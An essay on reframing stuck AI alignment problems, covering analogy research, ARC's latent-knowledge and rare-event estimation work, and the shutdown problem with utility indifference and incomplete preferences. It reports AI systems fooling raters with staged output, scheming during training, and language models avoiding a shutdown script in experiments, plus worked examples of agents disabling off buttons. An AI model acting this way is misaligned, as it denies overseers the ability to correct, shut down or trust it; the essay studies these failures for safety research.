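Comparing the stories made people more likely to notice the connection, but not more likely to solve the problem once they had a hint. The advantage in noticing disappeared after half an hour and a change of task. About 10 percent of people solve the problem without any story, so the last two groups may not have been using the stories until they got the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got more people to use the stories unprompted after a week, by giving them three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions about the relevant parts, and slightly rewording the tumour problem to emphasize the shared structure.

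A researcher can do something similar with a plain statement of her difficulty. Suppose she is stuck on how to reward correct answers that the judge cannot check. She might think of a publisher who pays for translations from a language that nobody in the office reads, and a homeowner who pays a builder to insulate a wall and then sees only the plaster. For each, she asks who does the work, what the person paying can observe, and what the payment depends on. In both cases the worker can earn as much by improving what the payer sees as by doing the job, and the same is true of an AI that stages a video for its raters. An economist or an auditor would understand that description and might recognize a problem they have worked on.

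### How far afield to look

Working scientists seem to use analogies much more readily than students in psychology experiments. For *The Analogical Paradox* (2001), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists used between 3 and 15 analogies in an hour's meeting. Most were near analogies, for example between two organisms or two similar experiments, and helped with everyday work such as explaining a strange result or designing the next test. Distant analogies were more useful for explaining an idea to outsiders.

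The recordings are a good reason to look for analogies in closely related problems first. Someone puzzled by a network that behaves differently after deployment should probably look at other machine learning failures before turning to immunology. But the recordings show only which analogies biologists used, in a field with plenty of solved problems nearby. They don't show that distant analogies would have failed, and a new field has fewer of these problems to draw on.

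Two large studies appear to disagree about whether it helps to work further from one's own field. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted for anyone to solve, in contests involving more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the field of the problem. By contrast, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that new work has less impact the further researchers move from their previous work. The study measured the move by how much the journals a paper cites differ from those its author cited before. Among papers with the smallest moves, 7.4 percent were in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent among those with the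 largest moves.

Hill and colleagues also looked at unexpected events that pushed people into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because weaker researchers move more often. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, and some of the penalty could come from readers overlooking good work by newcomers they don't know.

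The two results are compatible because the studies observed different activities. In the contests, a company had already chosen the problem and said what it wanted. An outsider could try an idea from her own field without leaving it, and would probably enter only if she thought she had one. Many people tried, the company needed only one success, and its reviewers judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. A researcher who changes fields has only one career in which to choose the question herself, learn what people have already tried, and persuade specialists that the answer matters.

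Contests therefore suit problems that insiders can state and whose answers they can check. Stuck alignment problems usually meet neither condition. If somebody posts "find a definition of honesty for neural networks" as a contest, the judges will have no agreed way to choose among the entries. It is safer for the outsider to supply tools and examples from her field while an alignment researcher supplies the failure stories and checks the proposals against them. Once they have a precise question, they can post it as a contest.

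### Practising with a known frame

A researcher can also collect frames before she needs them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, designed *Framing Practicum*, a series of short exercises, for this purpose. Each exercise teaches a mathematical idea as a habit of noticing a pattern, which Wentworth considers the hard part, and then asking the questions that go with it. To practise noticing, the reader has to find three examples unlike any she has seen before, though they don't have to be good or useful. She then applies the questions to them.

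Take stable equilibrium. A marble in a round bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push. The pattern to notice is anything that returns to the same state after a disturbance, or that stays suspiciously constant despite a lot of short-term noise. Readers of that exercise came up with the number of houses on fire in a city and the number of tabs open in a browser. Three more would be:

- the queues at two supermarket tills, which even out after a coach party joins one of them
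- the width of a footpath across a field, where grass grows in from the sides and walkers wear it away
- the water in a toilet cistern, which returns to the same level after each flush

The question is which changes will fade and which will move the resting point. Mowing a strip beside the footpath will widen it for a few weeks, while doubling the number of walkers will widen it for as long as they keep coming. Pouring a bucket of water into the cistern changes the water level only temporarily, but bending the float arm changes it permanently.

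Suppose a company finds that its chatbot flatters people. Engineers add an instruction not to, and the flattery stops. But the company keeps training the chatbot on users' ratings, and a month later the flattery returns. Someone who had done the exercise might recognize the pattern and suspect that the instruction only gave the behaviour a push, while the ratings determine where it settles. She would stop rewriting the instruction and look at what users reward. That would help, but she would still need ratings that favour correct answers over pleasant ones, which may be just as hard to get.

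The collection also shows how a frame can be too delicate to use. A later *Framing Practicum* post, by a different author, introduces semistable equilibrium, a resting point that attracts things on one side and repels them on the other. For example, suppose a point at position *x* on a line moves right at speed *x*². If it starts left of zero, it slows and approaches zero without passing it. If it starts right of zero, it moves away faster and faster.

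One commenter objected that this should almost never happen, because the smallest change in the parameters destroys it. If the speed is *x*² + 0.01, the point never stops anywhere. If it is *x*² − 0.01, there are two resting points, a stable one at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1. The author accepted this for fast systems but replied that some things approach this kind of resting point very slowly and rarely get a push, so we could still find them near it. That may be true of one suggested example, a couple always on the verge of breaking up. Changing a frame's assumptions slightly to see whether anything interesting remains is a good habit.

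Wentworth hopes his exercises will help, but his introduction reports no test of whether they do. The experiments with the general and the tumour give some reason for optimism, since finding three examples and answering questions about them resembles the training that worked after a week. But the participants in those experiments were looking for one particular solution, whereas a researcher with thirty frames in mind also has to choose among them.

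### Bringing in other fields

Several programmes have tried to produce new approaches to alignment by recruiting newcomers, and they differ in how much they require of them. Adam Shimi started Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It was a three-month paid fellowship that helped aspiring researchers find and formulate new conceptual approaches, which Shimi called research bets, and get funding for them. A newcomer in such a programme has to learn the field, choose a question and invent a frame in a few months, and there may be no accepted test of whether she has succeeded.

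The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began the same year. It recruits researchers from fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, and pairs them with mentors who work on AI safety. The fellow can keep using what she knows, and the mentor can tell her when a proposal fails for a reason insiders discovered years ago. How well this works depends heavily on the mentor. A mentor too attached to the existing frame will steer the fellow back into it, and one who knows little about her field may not notice when she stretches an analogy too far.

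The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to do most of the reframing for specialists. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, initially of £15 million, whose research agenda has sections restating alignment problems for complexity theorists, economists, cognitive scientists and others. A complexity theorist can start from the question of how a weak verifier could check the work of a much more powerful prover, which her field already studies, without first reading ten years of arguments about AI.

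This comes closest to the contests that outsiders won, and it has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the agenda has already chosen a frame for each discipline. If the economists' version leaves out whatever causes the failure, they can solve it perfectly and the AI will still stage its video. To guard against this, they could ask for the failure story along with the formal question, and check now and then that their assumptions still allow the failure to happen.

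These programmes choose their participants, some of whom would have had good ideas anyway, so a list of successful alumni wouldn't show how much the programme had contributed. A fairer comparison would be to offer places at random among equally promising applicants, then have judges assess everyone's later proposals without knowing who had attended. The judges would need a way to distinguish proposals with a useful new frame from those that only use impressive vocabulary.

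## Testing whether a new frame removes the difficulty or renames it

A new frame often looks better than the old one at first, because nobody has tried to break it yet. By the time its weaknesses appear, the people using it have learned its vocabulary and have reasons to judge it kindly. It is safer to choose the tests before starting work and to write down what would count as failing them. These five cover most of what can go wrong:

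1. Translate the new statement into plain words, leaving out the frame's special terms. Has anything changed?
2. Find the unknown that decided the old problem. Does the new frame derive it, measure it, assume it or leave it open?
3. Tell the old failure story again in the new frame. Does it still end badly?
4. Name a theorem, algorithm or experiment that the old frame did not supply.
5. State the price. Which cases does the new frame exclude?

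### A manual in Finnish

Suppose a company sells chainsaws in Finland, but nobody in its office reads Finnish. When the translator delivers the safety manual, the manager can check little more than the number of pages. One year the translator leaves a "not" out of a warning, and she pays him in full because she can't see the mistake.

A consultant offers her two new frames. In one, the company should aim for "semantic fidelity", meaning that the manual preserves the content of the original. In the other, a good manual is "invertible", meaning that a second translator who has never seen the English version can recover it from the Finnish.

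In plain words, semantic fidelity means that the Finnish manual should say what the English one says, which is what the manager already wanted. Invertibility means that someone translates the Finnish back into English and she compares the two English texts, which is a different task and one she can do.

The deciding unknown was whether the Finnish text has the right meaning, which fidelity leaves open. Invertibility lets her infer the answer by comparing the original with the English that comes back, as long as the second translator is competent and hasn't seen the original. When she reruns the failure story, she notices that the "not" is missing from that English. But she should try variations too. A lazy second translator might copy the English manual from the company's website. The comparison would then look perfect even though the Finnish warning was still wrong.

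Invertibility also gives her an experiment. She can ask a Finnish speaker to plant ten mistakes in a manual and count how many show up when it is translated back. But a clumsy word-for-word translation may pass the invertibility test easily, while a good translation of a joke may fail it. So framing the problem as fidelity renames her difficulty, while framing it as invertibility reduces the difficulty for plain instructions and shifts part of it to choosing the second translator.

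The answers usually sort a reframing like this:

| | Dissolve | Reduce | Relocate | Rename |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | The old question no longer arises | A smaller or more familiar question | The same question about another component | The same question |
| Deciding unknown | Nothing depends on it | Derived or measured, at least partly | Assumed, or left to another component | Still open |
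| Old failure story | No longer a failure, or impossible | Happens less often, or someone catches it | Happens through the new assumption | Happens as before |
| New result | An argument that the old assumption was optional | A method, a bound or a measurement | Perhaps, but about something else | None |

The table has no row for the assumptions a new frame adds, because they limit how far any of these verdicts applies. Listing them also shows when a frame only appears to dissolve a difficulty. If the consultant assumes that the translators are honest and careful, the "not" never goes missing. He hasn't dissolved the difficulty, though, because that requires giving up an assumption and he has added one.

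### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a version of the translation test for finding out whether two people disagree about the world or only about a word. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will agree once they settle what "planet" means, but two historians can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. In the test, the two sides stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. If they find one, they should discuss that instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably about the word, and Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the natural conclusion is to declare it over.

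Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a chatbot "has goals", and each predicts its behavior without using the words "goal", "want" or "try". One predicts that if users block the chatbot's usual way of getting high ratings, it will find another. The other predicts that it will carry on as before and get lower ratings. They can run an experiment to see which prediction is right. If they make the same prediction in every such case, a new theory of goals won't settle anything between them.

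The method has limits. Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter in practice, as when a law or contract depends on what counts as an AI system. He also argues that some concepts are bedrock, meaning that nobody can restate them in simpler terms. "Ought" may be one of them, in which case barring it would leave people with a real disagreement they couldn't express.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) suggests rewriting your own sentences without their key terms. He takes the idea from a party game in which you get your partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. His description of baseball includes "a long wooden cylinder to whack a thrown spheroid". The same exercise is useful for research proposals. "The overseer ensures that the model stays aligned" might become "a person reads some of the answers and marks down the ones she dislikes", which lets us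 ask about the answers she didn't read.

One reader worried that people would use the game of barring a word as a weapon. If someone bars the word "red" and you can't explain the colour without it, that doesn't show that red is an illusion. Similarly, a frame with a vague central term may still be about something real.

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky discusses whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. He explains, without picking a side, how human minds process words and why this makes people feel that there is something left to ask, and he continues until the feeling goes away. A reader pointed out that people can feel finished when they aren't. This hardly matters with the tree, because nothing else depends on the answer. But a researcher who no longer feels puzzled by "honesty" should still check whether the AI's staged video fools the raters.

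### Equivalent statements that help

Someone who relied only on the translation test would reject useful frames. The magic square adds nothing to the rules of number scrabble, but it makes the game much easier to play. In mathematics, a new frame can make an impractical calculation practical.

Multiplying two polynomials with 1,000 terms each normally takes a million products, because you multiply every term of one by every term of the other. But you can also describe a polynomial by its values at enough points. For example, in (1 + 2*x*)(3 + *x*), the first bracket equals 1, 3 and −1 at *x* = 0, 1 and −1, and the second equals 3, 4 and 2. Multiplying these values in pairs gives 3, 12 and −2. The answer is 3 + 7*x* + 2*x*², the only polynomial of degree two or less that takes those values at those points.

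For the large polynomials, multiplying the values takes only about 2,000 products. Converting coefficients into values and back leaves the polynomials unchanged, but it would usually take more work than multiplying values saves. The fast Fourier transform reduces that work by using points for which the calculations overlap. It takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps for *n* terms, which is on the order of 10,000 here, times a constant that accounts for the several conversions and the greater length of the product.

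In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to estimate what share of all directions lie on the chosen side of each of several random planes. Its method approximates the answer with polynomials, adding one plane at a time, but it has to be fast enough to compete with trying random directions. ARC reached the required speed by writing the polynomials as combinations of a standard set called Hermite polynomials instead of ordinary powers. Both forms can express every polynomial, so the new one was useful because it made the calculation faster. If nobody can name a calculation that an equivalent restatement makes easier, that is a reason to think it only renames the difficulty.

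### The charge that plans miss the hard part

Rerunning the failure story only helps if it is the right story. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares argued that current research proposals neglected a failure he considered central, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread rapidly to new kinds of task, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. In his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was focusing on the technical obstacles that seemed most central to him. The one he stressed was how to aim such a system at anything at all, which he thought harder than choosing where to aim it.

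One of the plans Soares criticized was ARC's idea of training a component to report what a network knows. He expected the reports to become unreliable just as the network's abilities took off. Christiano replied that Soares seemed to be saying only that ARC might not solve its problem, and that the discussion was too vague to show him why the problem was hard. Christiano has also pointed to his habit of writing down algorithms and trying to break them, and said that the two sides differ mainly over what kind of concreteness is possible.

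A plan misses the hard part of a problem if it assumes an answer to the open question without saying so. For example, a company might test its model in a thousand situations and assume that it will behave the same way in the next one, even after it has become far more capable. ARC was looking for a reporter that would stay accurate whatever the network learned, including in the case Soares described, so the right entry for ARC's plan was "open". Soares may still have been right that ARC wouldn't succeed, but a low chance of success doesn't mean that ARC had missed the problem.

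### From ontological crises to heuristic explanations

ARC's plan is one in a series of attempts to state the same difficulty. People want a system to keep a diamond in a vault, but the system's concepts may include no obvious match for "diamond", and people can check only the picture from a camera. In the failure case, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph in front of the lens, and the system gets full marks. The main unknown is what in the system's own model corresponds to what people meant.

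In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose theory of the world changes. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If its designers then give it a model based on quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. The designers could define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which exist under any theory, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate the readings.

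De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from the old model to the new one. Let *U* give a utility to each state of the old model. A function φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states, and the agent values the new state by averaging *U* over that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that makes the models agree as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same forecast as the new model does. The two models should also agree about the sensor readings.

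He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns there are five locations. The best of ten runs of a simple search program matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect.

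In the corridor, a new algorithm derives the unknown. But it requires both models to have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A small change to the example also brings the failure back. If the corridor also has a location with a painted screen that gives the same sensor reading as the right-hand end and responds identically to every move, de Blanc's criterion gives no reason to prefer the real end to the screen.

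John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers a case where the old model is in a person's head and nobody can read it directly. People care mostly about things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, they want distant strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People will give low rankings to worlds in which the news shows mass graves, so the AI may conclude that they prefer killings to go unreported. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's.

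De Blanc's program returns its best match whether or not there is a good one. Wentworth points out that there may be nothing to match, since a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy even though ghosts don't exist. He therefore asks which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts correspond to, and what "correspond" should mean. He leaves both questions open and offers no theorem or algorithm.

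By these tests, the essay comes close to renaming the difficulty, but it drops the assumption that a counterpart always exists and traces several seemingly unrelated failures to one cause. It also separates what people value from what their concepts refer to, and claims that reference is the hard part. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) found that readers were still conflating several related problems. One critic distinguished whether the AI has a concept like ours from how to construct a training signal that picks that concept out, a problem that remains even if the AI has the concept.

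In 2021 ARC assumed the AI had the relevant knowledge and asked how to get at it, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. An AI guards the diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. Researchers train a reporter to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can grade the answers only in situations that people understand. In those situations, a reporter that translates what the AI knows would get full marks, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers when a photograph of the diamond is blocking the camera, and the researchers don't know which answer to reward.

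This narrows a question about human values to a factual one with a yes or no answer. It also lets critics ask of any proposed training method why it wouldn't produce the reporter that imitates a person. To narrow the question, ARC set aside facts that the AI itself doesn't know. The problem remained unsolved, and the thief could still go undetected. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursued, though some were related to its next idea.

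That idea was to ask why the camera shows a diamond, which is usually because there is one in the vault. If researchers could explain the AI's normal predictions, they might flag any case where the same picture has a different cause, without finding the AI's concept of a diamond. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. An algorithm would use the explanations, which would be formal objects, possibly as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. They are heuristic because they can rely on reasonable guesses where no proof exists, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

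Here the reframing moved the difficulty into defining what counts as a different cause, which was about as hard as the original problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's personal views, says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold.

### The turn to sampling

ARC chose a narrower goal in 2025. Suppose researchers have a detector that labels each of a network's outputs catastrophic or harmless, and they want to know how often a catastrophe would occur. They could run the network on random inputs and count, but this is hopeless for very rare events. Say the detector goes off exactly when three independent events occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the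 structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs in all.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. For example, if a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, estimating its average output from 10,000 random runs gives a typical error of 0.005, so the estimator's typical error must be no larger. The estimator must work by deduction from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of this condition.

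The first version of the principle allowed all the difficulty to move into writing the explanation, because the explanation could simply state the answer for the estimator to copy. ARC fixed this by requiring one short explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions. Under a stronger version, finding the explanation should also take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor.

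This frame has produced results. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (ARC, 2026) studies a simple type of neural network whose weights are still random. For wide networks, ARC's estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice, and don't require running the network. ARC now has a benchmark for judging whether an estimate is good enough, which it previously lacked, and can also score outsiders' attempts. *Predicting a network without running*, by the blogger jamesrahenry, describes an ARC contest with more than $150,000 in prizes, some of which depend on an entry's score.

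But these networks are untrained. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and has yet to extend it to trained networks. A trained AI might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well for now so that it can pursue its own aims later, and an explanation of why it performs well in training could leave that out. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* saw no way to guarantee that it wouldn't. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group's answers had become much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting. ARC's plan also requires access to the training process, so that it can watch the structure form, because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal how it works.

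The detector now has to catch the photograph in front of the camera. *Competing with sampling* mostly sets aside the risk that a network smarter than the detector will fool it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to run ARC, says that pointing to something like a diamond is still the philosophically tangled part, and that his thoughts on it are far from complete.

One commenter thinks alignment researchers tend to push the difficulty into an abstraction, such as a reward function or a catastrophe detector, and then work rigorously on everything else. Whether an employee did what his manager intended depends on what she was trying to achieve, what she had misunderstood and how circumstances changed. The commenter doubts that anyone could work this out from the employee's reasoning alone, however completely they studied it.

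Christiano offered another reader a partial answer. People could ask the estimator how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if they investigated it. They could also ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and held a big inquiry at the most damning moment. They would then rely on the predicted result of a thorough investigation, which nobody has to carry out, instead of the judgment of a tired person watching a video. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what he wants, though an AI might still do something the inquiry would miss.

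If that works, the diamond problem will be smaller. So far, ARC has reduced the problem of estimating rare failures, though only for networks much simpler than any a company would deploy. It has only moved the problem of recognizing a failure. The commenter's complaint fairly describes this second result, but it doesn't make the estimates less accurate.

### When to stop

ARC published its report on latent knowledge roughly four years before it had a goal against which it could measure its progress. During a stretch like that, a researcher's own sense of progress is a poor guide to whether she should continue. The simplest rule is to set a time limit at the start and name a result that the frame should produce by then.

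Christiano comes close to having a stopping rule for ARC's research. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly confident that computational behaviour always has a good explanation, but puts the chance that such explanations are practical to find at less than even. Because the bet is specific, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if it fails. He also says that explaining a set of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. But he hasn't made the 6 to 12 months a deadline for the milestone, which a stopping rule would require.

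The result should be one that the old frame could not supply and that an outsider can check. A formal definition of honesty is too easy a target because anyone can write one. A better target is a definition that correctly sorts twenty specific cases chosen before it was written. For the chainsaw company, the rule might be that the manager will hire a Finnish engineer to read the manual unless the round trip exposes at least eight of the ten planted mistakes by the end of March.

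A strict time limit will sometimes end good work. If ARC had promised in 2021 to build a reliable reporter within two years or disband, it would never have reached the sampling principle. So it makes sense to set the limit for a small result, perhaps a proof for a toy case, and to end only that line of work if the date is missed. A researcher who misses the date can still ask for more time, but she should have to name a new result and explain to someone who isn't working on the frame why she expects to reach it when she didn't reach the last one.

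## Changing the formalism: the shutdown problem

A researcher who doubts her formalism can often keep most of the mathematics and change one part. The shutdown problem is a good case study because people have tried changing several parts, and one small example can show what each change achieves. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

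There are four common kinds of change, each with its own cost:

- Drop an axiom. The theory then covers more kinds of agent but predicts less about each one, and every theorem that used the axiom needs a new proof.
- Change the basic object, as Turner did when he compared trajectories instead of policies. Someone has to translate the old results, and the new object may be harder to observe.
- Weaken the guarantee. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and anyone who relies on the proof has to find out which kind she is in.
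- Make a fixed quantity variable. For example, an agent could be unsure of its own goal and learn it from people. Someone then has to choose the rule by which the quantity varies, and the old difficulty may come back there.

### A robot with a button

In statement (d), a delivery robot rolls out of its owner's reach so that she can't switch it off. Suppose the robot gets a utility of 10 from finishing the delivery and 0 from being shut down. The owner will press the off button with probability 0.5, and disabling the button lowers the robot's utility by 1. If the robot leaves the button working, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. A robot that maximizes expected utility will therefore disable the button, even if it has no fear of shutdown or wish to survive.

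The explanatory essay *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that results like this follow directly from maximizing expected utility. They don't depend on anything special about shutdown (the robot would treat a locked door the same way), which is a reason to suspect the formalism.

It is less clear that existing systems make this calculation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated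 the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. The behaviour therefore looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than like the robot's calculation, and the case for concern still depends mostly on what more capable planners would do.

One proposed solution makes the robot uncertain about its goal. Suppose it doesn't know whether the delivery is worth 10 to its owner or, because it might knock over her lamp, −20. The two are equally likely, and she will press the button only in the bad case. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while disabling it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) − 1 = −6. The robot now has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would learn from a press that the delivery is worth −20.

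This works only if the robot's uncertainty is about the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Making the agent uncertain moves the difficulty to choosing the rule it uses to learn its goal.

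### Paying the robot to be indifferent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong then asked what would happen if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off.

The simplest version is to reward the robot for shutting down. If shutdown is also worth 10, leaving the button alone gives 10 and disabling it gives 9, so the robot stops resisting.

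The reward for being shut down has to be about right. If it is 7, leaving the button alone is worth 8.5, so the robot goes back to resisting, which is worth 9. If it is 12, leaving the button alone is worth 11, but a robot that can press its own button loses only 0.1 by doing so and gets 11.9, so it seeks shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that if such an agent can't reach the button, it may do harm on purpose to get somebody else to press it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), nevertheless recommend giving an AI the goal of shutting down. They argue that an AI that escapes our control would then switch itself off, and that the danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

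When pressing and disabling the button each cost 1, any payment between 8 and 12 is safe. When each costs 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. More capable robots will presumably find easier ways to tamper with the button, so the payment will have to be more and more exact. The right payment also changes with what the robot expects to gain by continuing. If it picks up a second parcel and finishing becomes worth 20, a payment of 10 is too low.

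Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself. If somebody presses the button, the agent's utility is:

value of its behaviour at shutdown + value it would expect if nobody pressed − value it expects from its behaviour at shutdown

The last two terms are the compensation. On average the first and last terms cancel, so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any utility to change the probability of shutdown.

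Unfortunately, the robot won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose it notices that the wire to its button is loose, and tightening the wire would lower its utility by 0.1. Its expected utility is 9.9 if it tightens the wire, whether or not someone presses the button, and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire loose.

The same thing happens when far more is at stake. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines stop safely at shutdown would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. Say the designers value a safe stop at 0 and machines that keep running at −1,000. If the shutdown button is pressed, the agent expects 0 + 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 with the careful software and −1,000 + 10 − (−1,000) = 10 with the careless software. The compensation cancels out the disaster, so the agent writes the careless version.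 The wiki page *utility indifference* has a rule of thumb against putting a negative sign in front of a utility function, which would have caught this.

The compensation also gives the agent a reason to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the value it expects if nobody presses is 10. The compensation therefore gives it 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm.

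Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what an action causes might fix the coin problem, but that the careless software would be harder to fix. They suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximization altogether, though they didn't know what could replace it.

### Finding the axiom to drop

Thornley's paper helps here because it derives the difficulty from assumptions about preference that most people would accept. In the first of its three theorems, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem has six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out:

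- The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.

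An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will try to cause one. The agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

This is hard to arrange if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them exactly tied. Any small improvement to one option breaks a tie, as the second parcel did. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. That makes sense, because a patient agent puts more value on the future that shutdown would take away.

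Thorstad would reject the last of the six assumptions. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent that respects people's wishes might likewise care whether someone has asked it to stop. A request is also evidence that something is wrong, which the agent should take into account.

This may be the most natural answer for systems that already care about what people want. But Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train an aversion to tampering by hand. Soares and colleagues similarly worry that an agent that is penalized for misleading its programmers, but still gains from it, has a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops completeness instead.

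### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Most people's preferences have gaps. Someone who can't decide between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea will probably still be undecided if the mountain hotel takes five euros off the bill. If they had valued the two holidays exactly equally, the discount would have made them choose the mountains.

Thornley wants agents to have gaps like this between trajectories of different lengths, where the length is the time until shutdown. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A robot that satisfies POST prefers delivering two parcels to delivering one if it shuts down at six o'clock either way. But it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at six.

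These gaps can't be ties. If one parcel by noon were tied with both one parcel by six and two parcels by six, then those last two options would be tied with each other, but the robot prefers two parcels to one. So no single utility function can represent its preferences.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly. This raises the worry that the robot will choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, reply that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. The robot may think that disabling the button reduces the chance of an early shutdown from 50 percent to 1 percent, but not to zero, because there could be another switch. Either action leaves both run lengths possible, so the robot is choosing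 between two gambles over the same lengths.

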